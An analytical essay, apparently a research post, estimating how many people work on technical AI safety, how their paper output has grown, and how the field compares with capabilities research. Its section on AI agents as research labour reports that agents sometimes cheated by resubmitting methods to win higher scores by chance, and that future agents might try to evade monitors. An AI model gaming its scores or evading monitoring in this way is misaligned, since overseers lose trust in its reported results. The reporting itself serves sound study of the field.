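Earlier studies mostly used broader definitions. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched three academic databases for work from 1985 to 2019 and found a large increase since 2015. They looked for work on explainability, fairness, privacy and robustness as well as value alignment, and refined their searches until about 90% of sampled results were relevant. At least 3,052 of the papers had the keyword "machine learning", 1,017 had "decision trees", and 929 had "fuzzy systems". Their study could count a method for explaining a decision tree to a bank's customers as safety research, but Silva and Oduro's definition would exclude it.

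Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, show that the count of safety papers depends heavily on reading them. They searched for AI terms combined with words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", which gave 2,666 papers, and found another 117 by starting from influential papers. After screening and reading, they kept only 383, about one in seven. They rejected papers whose stated motivation didn't include a need for safe AI and papers useful only for one narrow application. Even among the 383, the largest group was about noisy data and outliers rather than the existential risks McAleese had in mind when he counted researchers.

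Two studies can also reach similar totals by counting different papers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, filtered 102,329 conference papers with keywords and a language model. They found 2,874 "pure" safety papers, which matched safety keywords but no ethics keywords. Silva and Oduro's total was fairly close, at 2,182, but they classified many papers differently. When they compared the two datasets, they found 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety. Their own screening had put only 27% of these under safety, with 31% under reliability, 32% under general machine learning and 10% under ethics.

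### Papers per counted researcher

The number of safety papers at the ten conferences rose from 160 in 2023 to 1,282 in 2025, or about eightfold. McAleese's published growth rate of 21% a year, which is probably too low, would make the workforce only 1.46 times larger after two years. Working back from his 604 FTEs in 2025 gives about 413 in 2023:

2023: 160 ÷ 413 ≈ 0.39 papers per researcher

2025: 1,282 ÷ 604 ≈ 2.12 papers per researcher

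The number of papers per researcher rises about 5.5-fold in two years. It still rises 4.7-fold if the workforce grew by 30% a year instead, and 3.4-fold using the screened papers, which grew more slowly, and 21% annual workforce growth. Safety researchers are very unlikely to have become this much more productive so quickly.

Computer science as a whole shows nothing like it. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, divided each paper equally among its authors, so that someone who writes a paper with three others gets credit for a quarter of it. The credits then add up to the number of papers:

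papers = number of authors × average credit per author

Growth in papers splits exactly into growth in the number of authors and growth in output per author, because output per author is the number of papers divided by the number of authors. In AI research on the preprint server arXiv, growth in the number of authors accounted for 102.7% of the growth in papers between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025. The share is above 100% because the average author's output fell slightly. At ICLR, one of the conferences in Silva and Oduro's study, growth in the number of authors accounted for 101.4% of the growth in submissions between 2017 and 2025.

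By the same method, growth in McAleese's workforce estimate explains only about 18% of the growth in safety papers (ln(1.46) ÷ ln(8.0)). If safety authors resemble other AI authors, the number of people publishing on safety must also have grown about eightfold, and most of them must be missing from his count.

### Who wrote the other papers

Even if the researchers on McAleese's list had written all 160 safety papers in 2023, the same output per person would give only about 234 papers in 2025. Other people would have written the remaining 1,048 of that year's papers, or 82%. The true share is probably higher, since some of the 2023 papers must have come from people outside his list.

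Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 people who had published only on safety, although 87% of them had just one paper in the dataset. The 1,233 with two or more papers are still twice as many as McAleese's 604, but the dataset covers almost six years, and some of these authors may have moved on. Many are probably at universities. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) attributes 438 generative AI papers about safety and reliability to academic institutions and 255 to companies between January 2020 and March 2025.

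But academics missing from the count can explain the rise in the ratio only if they started publishing on safety faster than the dedicated organisations grew. Some probably started publishing on safety without changing their work much. Silva and Oduro classed robustness research as reliability when it was on image classifiers, but as safety when it was on large language models. Someone who spent 2020 finding ways to fool an image classifier and 2025 finding ways to fool a chatbot would enter the safety count, even if they thought of it as the same line of research.

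This explanation fits the topics that grew most. Research on attacking, constraining and testing models rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, or from about 6 papers to about 770. Agent foundations, which overlaps much less with ordinary machine learning, grew only from 6 papers to about 8.

Authors could also have relabelled existing work as safety research when safety became more fashionable. This would easily mislead the classifier, which read only titles and abstracts. Silva and Oduro found that safety became more central to the papers as the field grew, but this could reflect either real commitment or authors learning to mention safety in the first sentence of the abstract. Reading full papers from both years would help distinguish these explanations.

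The definition may also be too broad. It includes interpretability research on toy models, for example, whether or not the authors care about catastrophic risk. But if this inflated the number of papers by the same factor in 2023 and 2025, the growth rate would be unaffected. It would overstate growth only if the borderline topics expanded faster than the rest, as research on chatbots probably did.

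The conferences grew by a factor of 1.88 between 2023 and 2025, and the rest of the increase in safety papers came from a 4.3-fold rise in their share of all papers. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports longer-term growth at five leading AI conferences, from 1,206 papers in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024. A bigger conference doesn't make individual researchers more productive, and ICLR grew because more people submitted papers. Extra space would increase papers per safety researcher only if it led the same people to publish work they would otherwise have left on a blog or failed to get accepted.

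Li and colleagues found that authors who published in both 2021 and 2025 produced more on average in 2025, but that newcomers with lower output kept the overall average nearly constant. Experienced safety researchers may well be writing more papers too, perhaps with help from AI. But their output would have had to grow more than fivefold in two years to account for the whole rise in papers.

A valid ratio of papers to researchers uses the same people and the same definition of safety in both counts. Calculating one from McAleese's 604 FTEs would require listing the researchers by name, finding their safety papers, and dividing credit for each paper among all its authors. A paper by one METR researcher on the list and two university students outside it would add a third of a paper to the total. The list would also have to include researchers who published nothing, because leaving them out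 would overstate output per researcher.

Roytburg and Miller's data come closer to this standard because the papers and authors are from the same dataset. Dividing the 2,874 safety papers by the 9,634 safety-only authors gives about 0.3 papers per author over nearly six years. This is slightly too high because some of the papers had co-authors who also published on ethics. The figure is far below 2.1 papers a year mainly because the author count includes thousands of people who wrote one safety paper with several co-authors and would add very little to a count of full-time researchers.

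### Does doubling the researchers double the output?

In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese tried to predict how output would change as the field grew. He used Lotka's law, a rule of thumb according to which most authors write very little and a few write a lot:

number of authors with X papers = C / X^n

C is the number of authors with one paper, and n determines how quickly the numbers fall. McAleese found that n = 2.3 best fitted six months of posts on the Alignment Forum. He set C at 80, so the formula predicts 80 people with one post, about 16 with two and about 6 with three. Doubling C also doubled the total number of posts, so he concluded that a field's productivity grows linearly with the number of researchers.

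However, the formula guarantees this result. Since C/X^n authors write X posts each, they contribute C/X^(n−1) posts between them, and the total is:

total posts = C × (1 + 1/2^(n−1) + 1/3^(n−1) + …)

If n and the largest number of posts per person stay fixed, so does everything inside the brackets. Doubling C therefore doubles the total, whether n is 2, 2.3 or 3 and regardless of the Alignment Forum data. By holding n fixed, McAleese assumed that the larger field would have the same mix of prolific and occasional authors, and hence the same average output per author.

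Doubling C does not double the total number of posts if n also changes. Suppose nobody writes more than 20 posts in six months. With n = 2.3, the sum in brackets is about 2.59, so 80 people with one post each (C = 80) imply about 207 posts in total. If the field grows mainly by adding people who write once or twice, n might rise to 2.6, which lowers the sum to about 2.01. Doubling C to 160 then gives about 322 posts, 56% more.

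The data from Li and colleagues are better evidence on whether output keeps pace with the number of authors. Average output in computer science stayed nearly constant as the number of authors grew, so McAleese's conclusion may be roughly right for total output. But the gap between high-output and low-output authors widened, even among people with similar records a few years earlier. A small field is also less predictable, because one person can change the shape of the curve. The outlier at the far right of McAleese's chart was one independent researcher, John Wentworth.

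More posts would also do little good if the main problems were hard to divide among more people. McAleese thought a larger field would help most if researchers could work on separate parts of a problem at once, or if the field attracted more exceptionally talented people.

### How much academic work helps

If most safety papers come from outside the dedicated organisations, it matters how useful those papers are. Gavin Leech, whose estimate Hilton later adapted, argued in 2020 that academia might contribute about as much to making advanced AI safe as the dedicated safety community. He reasoned that academia is so large that even a very small share of useful work could add up to a lot.

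Leech estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. He then estimated how much of their work was relevant. Some research on capabilities also helps to make current systems safe, and some research on current systems also helps to make AGI safe:

relevant share = share of short-term safety work that helps with AGI × (capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety + dedicated short-term safety work)

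Suppose, using invented numbers, that 4.5% of academic AI research is capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety, another 2% is dedicated to short-term safety, and a tenth of this work helps with AGI. That is 0.65% of the total, or 585 people out of 90,000. Leech assumed that adjacent work was 80% less effective than work aimed directly at AGI, which makes the 585 equivalent to 117 dedicated researchers. If only a hundredth of this work helps with AGI, the result is about 12. The estimate depends heavily on whether methods for current systems carry over to much more powerful ones.

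Several people thought Leech had been too generous to academia. One person who replied gave about a 30% chance that he was roughly right about the relative contributions, but thought it more likely that the penalty for adjacent work should be larger. They argued that alignment needs people who concentrate on it, and that research with other aims usually misses the core problems. They guessed that the dedicated community did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. The remaining 30% for everyone else is less than Leech's model suggests, but not far from his claim that the two contributions are of the same order of magnitude.

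Someone who deployed AI systems in hospitals replied that Leech had left out industry, where companies had strong commercial reasons to make their products robust. But they thought that more than 90% of research on explaining AI models had very little value for understanding how the models work. Another commenter was unsure whether researching a relevant topic without existential risk in mind made the work 10% or 98% less useful. Todd pointed out that most problems benefit from indirect work, so such work makes AI safety less neglected relative to other causes only if AI safety benefits from it more than they do.

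Leech came to think that his numbers were wrong but his argument was sound, and said the model would be much more useful if someone could replace the headcount with any measure of productivity on the real problem.

The 2025 papers show how much the discount matters. Suppose dedicated researchers wrote 234 of the 1,282 papers and other people wrote the remaining 1,048:

| Discount on other people's papers | Equivalent number of dedicated papers |
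|---|---|
| 10% | 1,177 |
| 80% | 444 |
| 98% | 255 |

The right discount is probably smaller for these papers than for academic AI research in general, because they already meet a fairly narrow definition of safety. Even so, estimates of the field's useful output in 2025 could plausibly differ by a factor of two or more, depending on how useful one considers academic work.

### What paper counts leave out

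Some safety research never becomes a conference paper. Silva and Oduro left workshops, journals, preprints, company reports and separate conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks out of their count. They drew on technical reports by METR and Anthropic to define safety, but their rules would exclude those reports.

Counting conference papers understates the output of some kinds of research much more than others. McAleese's 2025 list has 100 FTEs in model evaluations, but Silva and Oduro found only 11 papers over six years whose main topic was evaluating dangerous capabilities. Another 91 were about evaluating harm and trustworthiness more generally, and 2 were about control. The organisations that do this work don't seem unproductive, but they often publish on their own websites or report directly to companies and governments. A university group that invents new jailbreaks would look far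 more productive than the AI Security Institute if only conference papers were counted.

Some researchers also choose not to publish. Juric and colleagues note that MIRI had decided to keep most of its work private for security reasons, and that many interesting ideas appeared only in blog posts and their comments. Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, and Google DeepMind, for example, publishes little of its practical safety work.

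Paper counts can also miss the value of software. Petri, an open-source tool, tests models in simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. It counts as one publication at most, but other researchers can use it in their own experiments, which may save them far more time than an ordinary paper would.

Counting papers also treats them all as equally valuable. Leech thought two ideas from the dedicated community in 2019 were more significant than any of the nine academic contributions he had listed from the previous two decades. Even a careful reader might struggle to rank this year's papers, because their value depends on which methods will work on future systems. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics and 0.8% used evidence from deployed systems, so the papers contain little direct evidence about whether their methods work in practice.

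### AI agents as research labour

AI agents now do some of the work that these headcounts are meant to measure. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), agents worked on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, the agents outperformed human researchers. A larger study followed in August.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, put agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten problems, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs). Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor then checked its code for rule-breaking. If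 the code passed, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result. The agents shared their results so they could build on each other's methods.

The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A method that raised a model from 40% to 70% on a test, for example, would close half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined three to five tests for each problem using a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if the model failed to improve on even one test. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a test that the agents had never seen.

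For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing methods for seven of the problems. All of them had written a paper on at least one of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Five agents working for 6.4 hours at about $4 an hour each cost about $128, excluding the computing needed to train the models. Each person was paid $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 for eight hours.

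The comparison was unfair to the human researchers because they had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per problem and saw how each one scored. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and six human researchers closed 20%, but the human figure is an average over all their proposals. The company also says that Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues see the result as evidence for a division of labour, not as a direct comparison. People would choose what to measure, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine them.

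The agents did about as well in 30 runs that started from a human idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. This suggests that human guidance added little on these problems. But people had already done some of the hardest work by deciding which failures mattered and building tests for them. In theoretical research, or for failures too rare or new to have a test, the agents would have no score to improve.

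The agents also need supervision. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually because an agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods that the researchers reported as successes came from those attempts. Chen and colleagues warn that future agents might try harder to avoid detection, in which case people would have to use some of the time saved on experiments to check the agents.

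In a separate early test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The test covered only the same ten problems, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that Claude can do this work. Still, the result is fairly good evidence that agents can already do a useful part of safety research at a frontier company.

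Neither a headcount nor a paper count records this labour properly. The August study would count as one paper by three authors, but the agents wrote 1,601 short papers for it, more than all the safety papers at the ten conferences in 2025. Full-time equivalents don't help much, because an agent can work day and night and may be very good at one task and useless at another. At $4 an hour, running one continuously for a year would cost about $35,000, excluding the cost of training models. If a safety organisation bought agents instead of hiring more people, its output per researcher could rise even if each person did no more work.

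## Comparisons with the capabilities workforce

The best-known comparison is in a March 2023 post by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who accepted the estimate of 300 technical safety researchers and compared it with 100,000 capabilities researchers, a ratio of about 300 to 1. The estimate of 300 ultimately draws on a list of organisations, but the 100,000 figure has much less support.

### How Aschenbrenner reached 100,000

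He started from ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, which had 30,000 attendees in 2021. He thought it plausible that at least 100,000 people worked on machine learning and AI research in total. He didn't explain how he got from 30,000 to 100,000, so the estimate amounts to a guess that fewer than a third of the world's researchers in the field attended ICML.

He then called all the attendees capabilities researchers. But an attendee could be a student, a recruiter or a biologist who uses neural networks to sort images of cells, and some must have been safety researchers. One reader, arguing for a slowdown, applied the number even more broadly, to researchers, developers and entrepreneurs together.

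The figure of 100,000 is believable as a rough count of everyone in AI research. Leech had estimated 84,000 to 103,000 academics alone, and in 2022 Todd estimated that over 100,000 people were working on capabilities and 100 on safety, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. But his agreement with Aschenbrenner is weak evidence for the 100,000 figure, because the post that was probably the source of Aschenbrenner's 300 also quoted Todd's 100,000.

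An earlier guess, on LessWrong in 2018, was 10,000 capabilities researchers, with a range of 1,000 to 100,000. With about 50 safety researchers that year, the ratio could have been anywhere between 20 to 1 and 2,000 to 1. Todd's figure of 100,000 is at the top of the 2018 range, so the two guesses can't show whether the capabilities workforce grew between 2018 and 2022.

McAleese objected in a footnote that Todd's figure would be far lower under McAleese's own definition, which covers only people who push the state of the art forward. He didn't say how much lower, though he thought capabilities researchers almost certainly outnumbered safety researchers. His definition is better for judging whether safety research can keep up, since a paper that applies an existing model to crop disease doesn't bring dangerous systems closer. The broad count is more useful for recruitment. Aschenbrenner found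 the size of the machine-learning community encouraging because safety teams could hire from it.

He also gave a ratio for OpenAI, where about 7 of 400 employees were on the team working on aligning systems more capable than people. He described that ratio, about 57 to 1, as a little better than the worldwide one, but it is nearly six times better. McAleese put the number of technical safety researchers at OpenAI in 2022 at 20, which lowers the ratio to 20 to 1.

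### Better counts of the larger side

CSET's June 2026 report uses a much more careful method. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita count 519,000 AI development workers, or 0.3% of everyone employed in the United States. These workers' jobs require specialised knowledge and directly contribute to designing, training, fine-tuning, scaling or deploying models, or to writing the software around them.

To get this total, they trained a classifier on job adverts and ran it on 484.6 million adverts posted since 2010. It flagged 1.6 million as AI development jobs. They then assumed that AI jobs make up the same share of an occupation's current staff as of its adverts. For example, 52% of adverts for data scientists were for AI development, so roughly half of all data scientists would count towards the total. They acknowledge that nobody has tested this assumption directly for AI roles. If AI work is a growing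 part of an occupation, its share of recent adverts will be higher than its share of current staff.

The classifier may also flag too many adverts. In a test on 108 hand-labelled adverts, 86% of those it flagged were for AI development jobs. But nearly half the adverts in the test were for such jobs, compared with about 0.3% in the full data. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand ordinary adverts, about 480,000 of the 1.6 million it flagged would be mistakes.

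Who the definition includes is a bigger problem for comparisons with safety. It counts a project manager on a technical AI team, as CSET explained in April, but not a cloud database administrator. Data managers and vice presidents of engineering make up a large part of the total, but McAleese's safety count leaves out most people in the equivalent jobs at safety institutes.

Lightcast's *Who is Building the Generative AI We Use?* finds about 40,000 people in specialised AI engineering roles in the United States, mostly machine-learning engineers. That is a thirteenth of CSET's total, which also used Lightcast data. The smaller figure is closer to what McAleese had in mind, but it classifies people by occupation, so it could miss a frontier researcher whose profile says "member of technical staff".

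Conference authors are another possible denominator, and they at least do research. NeurIPS, another of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors in 2025, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*. McAleese's 604 technical FTEs would be 2.4% of that number. However, 41% of the authors whose careers Carnegie traced work in China, and his list has only one clearly Chinese group, with 10 FTEs. Leaving China out of both sides raises the share considerably:

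594 ÷ (0.59 × 25,677) ≈ 3.9%

NeurIPS authors are a poor guide to the frontier companies, which keep much of their work secret. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, studied 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences and found that collaboration with industry was shrinking in machine learning. NeurIPS authors also include many people who work on safety. Silva and Oduro found that 6.4% of papers across ten conferences were about safety. If the share at NeurIPS was the same, and safety papers had as many authors as others, about 1,600 of the 25,677 NeurIPS authors were safety authors, well over twice McAleese's total.

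Staff numbers at the frontier companies are the closest measure of how many people advance the state of the art, but the available figures cover all employees, not just researchers. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a LessWrong post from around September 2025, gives about 7,400 people at OpenAI, 6,700 at Google DeepMind and 2,300 at Anthropic. McAleese's estimates of safety staff from the same month equal 0.2%, 0.4% and 1.7% of these totals. He probably missed many safety staff at all three companies, so their order is more reliable than the percentages.

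The LessWrong post's figures for the three companies add up to 16,400 employees. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a reprint of Olson's column, puts the total at just over 11,000 six months later, even with xAI included. The LessWrong post relies mostly on market research firms, which don't publish their methods and tend to give higher numbers than the press. OpenAI's Noam Brown has cautioned against the higher figures for his company. If the higher figures are right, the 373 safety staff that Glass.ai found were at most 2.3% of employees, and Olson's 3.4% is too high.

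### Shares from 0.1% to 6.4%

| Safety share | Safety side | Compared with | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 604 technical FTEs worldwide (McAleese, 2025) | 519,000 AI development workers in the US (Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita) | How small is dedicated safety research next to the AI job market? |
| 0.3% | 300 technical researchers (Aschenbrenner, 2023) | 100,000 people in AI research | How many people could safety teams recruit from? |
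| 2.4% | 604 technical FTEs (McAleese, 2025) | 25,677 NeurIPS authors (Carnegie Endowment) | How does the field compare with published machine-learning researchers? |
| 3.4% | 373 safety staff, broadly defined (Olson, 2026) | 11,000 employees of four companies | How do frontier companies divide their staff? |
| 6.4% | 1,282 safety papers (Silva and Oduro, 2025) | 20,160 accepted papers | How much of published research is about safety? |

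The share of papers is about twenty times Aschenbrenner's share of people. Part of the difference is timing. In 2023, when he wrote, safety papers were 1.5% of those accepted at the ten conferences, about five times his 0.3%. By 2025 their share had risen another 4.3-fold:

5 × 4.3 ≈ 21

The fivefold difference within 2023 comes mostly from who is counted as a safety researcher. Aschenbrenner's 300 were full-time specialists, whereas a count based on papers includes anyone who wrote one on safety, even a student who spent the rest of the year on something else. The rise since then is partly real growth and perhaps partly researchers relabelling existing work as safety.

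The company share falls in between because its safety count and its employee total are both broad. Glass.ai looked for security staff and temporary fellows as well as alignment researchers, and the 11,000 employees presumably include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. Many employees outside safety don't make systems more powerful either, though Olson calls investment in safety roles "a rounding error" next to the money going into more powerful systems. If a third of the 11,000 were researchers, including all 373 safety staff, the safety share of researchers would be about 10%.

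Aschenbrenner's ratio compares a narrow count of safety researchers with a broad count of capabilities researchers. A doctoral student who makes image classifiers more robust would be counted among his 100,000 capabilities researchers, not his 300 safety researchers. The comparison with CSET's total has the same fault, and it also compares a worldwide count with an American one.

Equally broad definitions on both sides give a much lower ratio. If papers are a fair guide to how researchers spend their time, about 15 people work on everything else for each one working on safety. Equally narrow definitions give a similar ratio, although this takes more guesswork. If a third of the 16,400 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic advance the state of the art, that makes about 5,500 people, or 9 for each of McAleese's 604. Doubling the 5,500 to allow for Meta, xAI, Chinese companies and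 universities brings the ratio to 18 to 1.

The ratio of capabilities to safety workers in comparable jobs is probably between 10 to 1 and 20 to 1. Capabilities research is still far larger, but the imbalance is much less extreme than "300 to 1" suggests.

The ratio also matters less for neglectedness than people tend to assume. If progress grows with the logarithm of the number of safety researchers, the value of adding one depends on how many there already are, whether 5,000 or 500,000 people work on capabilities. The size of the capabilities workforce becomes important if safety research has to be finished before systems reach a certain level of capability. In that case, the relative growth rates of the two workforces may be more informative than their ratio in any one year.

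### Which side is growing faster

The commenter who thought capabilities research was growing by 30% to 40% a year, faster than McAleese's 21% for safety, used figures that match 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 by March 2025, Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled, and the number of machine-learning papers had roughly doubled every two years. Treating the company figures as covering four years gives:

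OpenAI: (3,000/300)^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 78% a year

A company that tripled: 3^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 32% a year

Machine-learning papers: 2^(1/2) − 1 ≈ 41% a year

The commenter's range fits the second and third lines but doesn't account for the first. 80,000 Hours is less precise. It says that people who advance capabilities are hard to distinguish from those who sell the product or do other machine-learning research, and it considers workforces that double every one to three years, which is growth of 26% to 100% a year.

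Growth rates based on paper counts vary widely with the papers included. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* (2025), all AI publications rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to over 242,000 in 2023, or 9% a year. Paper counts at the ten conferences in Silva and Oduro's study grew by 37% a year between 2023 and 2025. Both rates are reasonable proxies for growth in the number of researchers, because growth in AI papers has come almost entirely from growth in the number of authors. The conferences are probably closer to the relevant research, but their figure covers only two years.

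Correcting McAleese's 21% to about 30%, the rate between his two direct counts, removes most of the gap. This makes a large difference over time. If there are 100 capabilities researchers per safety researcher today and capabilities grows by 35% a year, then after five years:

Safety grows by 21%: 100 × (1.35/1.21)^5 ≈ 173 to 1

Safety grows by 30%: 100 × (1.35/1.30)^5 ≈ 121 to 1

But the gap remains when the safety field is compared with the frontier companies. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* estimates that the number of employees grows by 100% a year at OpenAI, 140% at Anthropic and 40% at Google DeepMind. Data from the research institute Epoch AI imply 70% for OpenAI and 200% for Anthropic. Even the lowest of these rates is higher than any that McAleese's data support for the safety field. However, these are rates for young companies and can't last. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*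 extrapolates them to 2047, when OpenAI would have 32 billion employees, and calls the result ridiculous. Many of the new employees must also work in sales and support, given how quickly revenue has grown.

Comparing a company's safety staff with the rest of its staff avoids some of these problems. Google DeepMind's safety team nearly doubled in the 20 months to August 2024, or around 47% a year. The whole company grew by about 40% a year, so the safety team's share of staff probably held steady or rose slightly.

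The share of OpenAI's staff working on AGI safety seems to have fallen. The company had 770 employees in late 2023, and Kokotajlo estimates that about 30 people, or nearly 4%, had worked on AGI safety. About 16 of them remained by August 2024. If total staff had grown at 70% to 100% a year, those 16 made up 1.2% to 1.4% of employees. The share was higher if OpenAI had hired new safety researchers.

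Outside the companies and dedicated institutes, safety may be growing faster than capabilities. The number of safety papers at the ten conferences grew by a factor of 2.8 a year between 2023 and 2025, while the total number of papers grew by a factor of 1.37 a year. McAleese suspected, in a comment on the forum thread *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, that the number of academics working on safety had grown faster than the new organisations connected to effective altruism. His lists are most likely to miss these academics, so his growth rate could be too low even after the correction.

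None of these rates include work done by AI. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by forecasters at the AI Futures Project that AI tools have made coders at AI companies about twice as productive. If safety researchers get the same boost, the ratio of safety to capabilities research doesn't change. If capabilities teams get better models earlier, or more computing power to run them on, the gap in research effort would widen even if both workforces grew at the same rate.

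### Work that belongs to both sides

To calculate a ratio of safety to capabilities researchers, each researcher has to be counted as one or the other, but some of the most common work at AI companies contributes to both. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they rated highly. Companies use RLHF to make chatbots both safer and more commercially valuable.

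Aschenbrenner treats RLHF as alignment research and says it works fairly well on current models. He expects it to fail once models produce plans or code too complicated for people to rate reliably. On this view, an engineer who improves RLHF for the next product is working on alignment but contributes little to the problem Aschenbrenner thinks is neglected. He applies the same test to the rest of the field and finds that hardly anyone is working on the core difficulties, so by his own standard the figure of 300 is far too high.

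A job can be reclassified from safety to capabilities even if the work changes little. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt describes complaining to 80,000 Hours about jobs on its board. The organisation removed one of them, for a software engineer on a "Human Data Team", because it looked potentially more focused on capabilities than the advert it had originally received. Remmelt objects that the board still lists other jobs that help AI companies grow commercially, such as prompt engineering and IT support. Someone who accepted this argument would count people in these jobs as capabilities workers, although CSET wouldn't count most IT support as AI development.

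Full-time equivalents work for a researcher who spends Mondays on safety and the rest of the week on capabilities, but not for an hour spent on RLHF, which serves both purposes at once. Counting half of that hour toward each would be arbitrary.

The choice matters because the safety side is so small. Arb Research estimated that more than 500 FTEs work on iterative alignment, which includes much of this dual-purpose training. Suppose exactly 500 do, that none of them are among McAleese's 604, and that both of the capabilities totals used earlier include them:

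| Where the 500 count | Ratio with 100,000 in capabilities | Ratio with 5,500 in capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| All capabilities | 166 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Half on each side | 117 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
| All safety | 90 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 |

Moving 500 people, or 0.5% of the 100,000, from the capabilities count to the safety count nearly halves the first ratio, almost entirely because the safety count grows from 604 to 1,104. The choice between the two capabilities totals changes the ratio by a factor of 18 to 20. The boundary around safety would be the larger source of error only if the capabilities count were accurate to within a factor of about two.

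Whether to count the 500 as safety researchers depends on what the ratio is for. Companies would do most of this work anyway, because customers want chatbots that follow instructions. The work is therefore weak evidence of how much a company is willing to spend on safety for its own sake, and someone judging that should leave the 500 out. A newcomer deciding where to work should include them, because hundreds of well-paid people are already working on those problems.

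## Should output be judged relative to the size and age of the field?

Aschenbrenner used his ratio of 300 to 1 to warn that too few people worked on safety. Others use the same ratio to defend the field's record, arguing that nobody should expect many results yet if hardly anyone has worked on the problem.

### The case for adjusting

The argument is that research output depends on how many people do the work and for how long, and that technical safety research has had few people, most of whom started recently. If both premises are true, a modest total is weak evidence that the researchers are unproductive or that the problem is intractable.

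McAleese's counts support the premise about people and time. If the field grew at a constant yearly rate g until it reached 604 FTEs in 2025, the total work done by the end of that year is:

604 × (1 + g) ÷ g

This gives about 2,600 person-years at 30% growth and 3,500 at 21%. Around half of that work (54% and 44%, respectively) was done between 2023 and 2025. Google DeepMind's 6,700 or so employees, most of whom aren't safety researchers, work that many person-years in roughly five or six months.

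One forum user argued in 2022 that the field had made about as much progress as anyone would predict from its numbers. About 150 people worked on technical safety full time that year, compared with perhaps five a decade earlier. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Aschenbrenner similarly called the lack of progress "~zero evidence that alignment isn't tractable", because the same effort wouldn't have been enough to build GPT-4 either. A reader replied that his estimates of 100,000 ML capabilities researchers and 300 alignment researchers were why they still had hope: "Humanity has not tried to solve alignment yet." Someone else thought this reply was meant to inspire people rather than tell them anything useful.

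The reply's argument only covers complete solutions. If alignment would take 20,000 person-years, nobody would expect a solution after 3,000, so the lack of one doesn't count against alignment being solvable. But a lack of partial progress could still be evidence against it. Suppose that by now a solvable problem would have an 80% chance of yielding some clear partial progress, and an unsolvable one a 20% chance. Someone who began with a 50% belief that alignment is solvable, and then found no partial progress, should lower that belief to 20%. How much the field's record counts against solvability therefore depends largely on whether it has made partial progress on the problems that matter, and people disagree about that.

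Adjusting for size also doesn't answer people who think alignment is impossible for reasons unrelated to how much researchers have achieved so far. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, replying to *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, argued that it may be unsolvable even in principle, because people's values conflict, as do the interests of companies and nations, and because advanced AI would affect other species too. Another commenter replied that an AI system aligned with almost any psychologically normal person would still be an acceptable outcome, which is a much easier target.

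### Productive, sufficient or worth joining

People who judge the field's record may be asking how productive its researchers are, whether their work is enough to address the risk, or what one more researcher would add. Productivity is output per researcher, which can be compared across fields. Whether the work is enough depends on total progress and on how soon dangerous systems will exist. For someone thinking of joining, the relevant figure is marginal output, which can be far from the average.

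An invented field shows how far apart the answers can be. It has 100 researchers, and each solves three problems a year, while researchers in comparable fields solve two. Dangerous AI systems will arrive in five years, and making them safe requires solutions to 3,000 problems. The field will have solved:

100 × 3 × 5 = 1,500

These researchers are 50% more productive than their peers, and they will finish half of the work. Reaching 3,000 would take another 300 solutions a year. If newcomers were as productive as the existing researchers, 100 of them would be enough. But if the experienced researchers have no time to supervise them and each newcomer solves one problem a year, the field would need 300 newcomers.

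A small, young field deserves some allowance when people judge how productive its researchers are, but not when they judge whether the work is sufficient. AI companies won't delay dangerous systems just because safety research started late.

### Whether small, young fields do more per person

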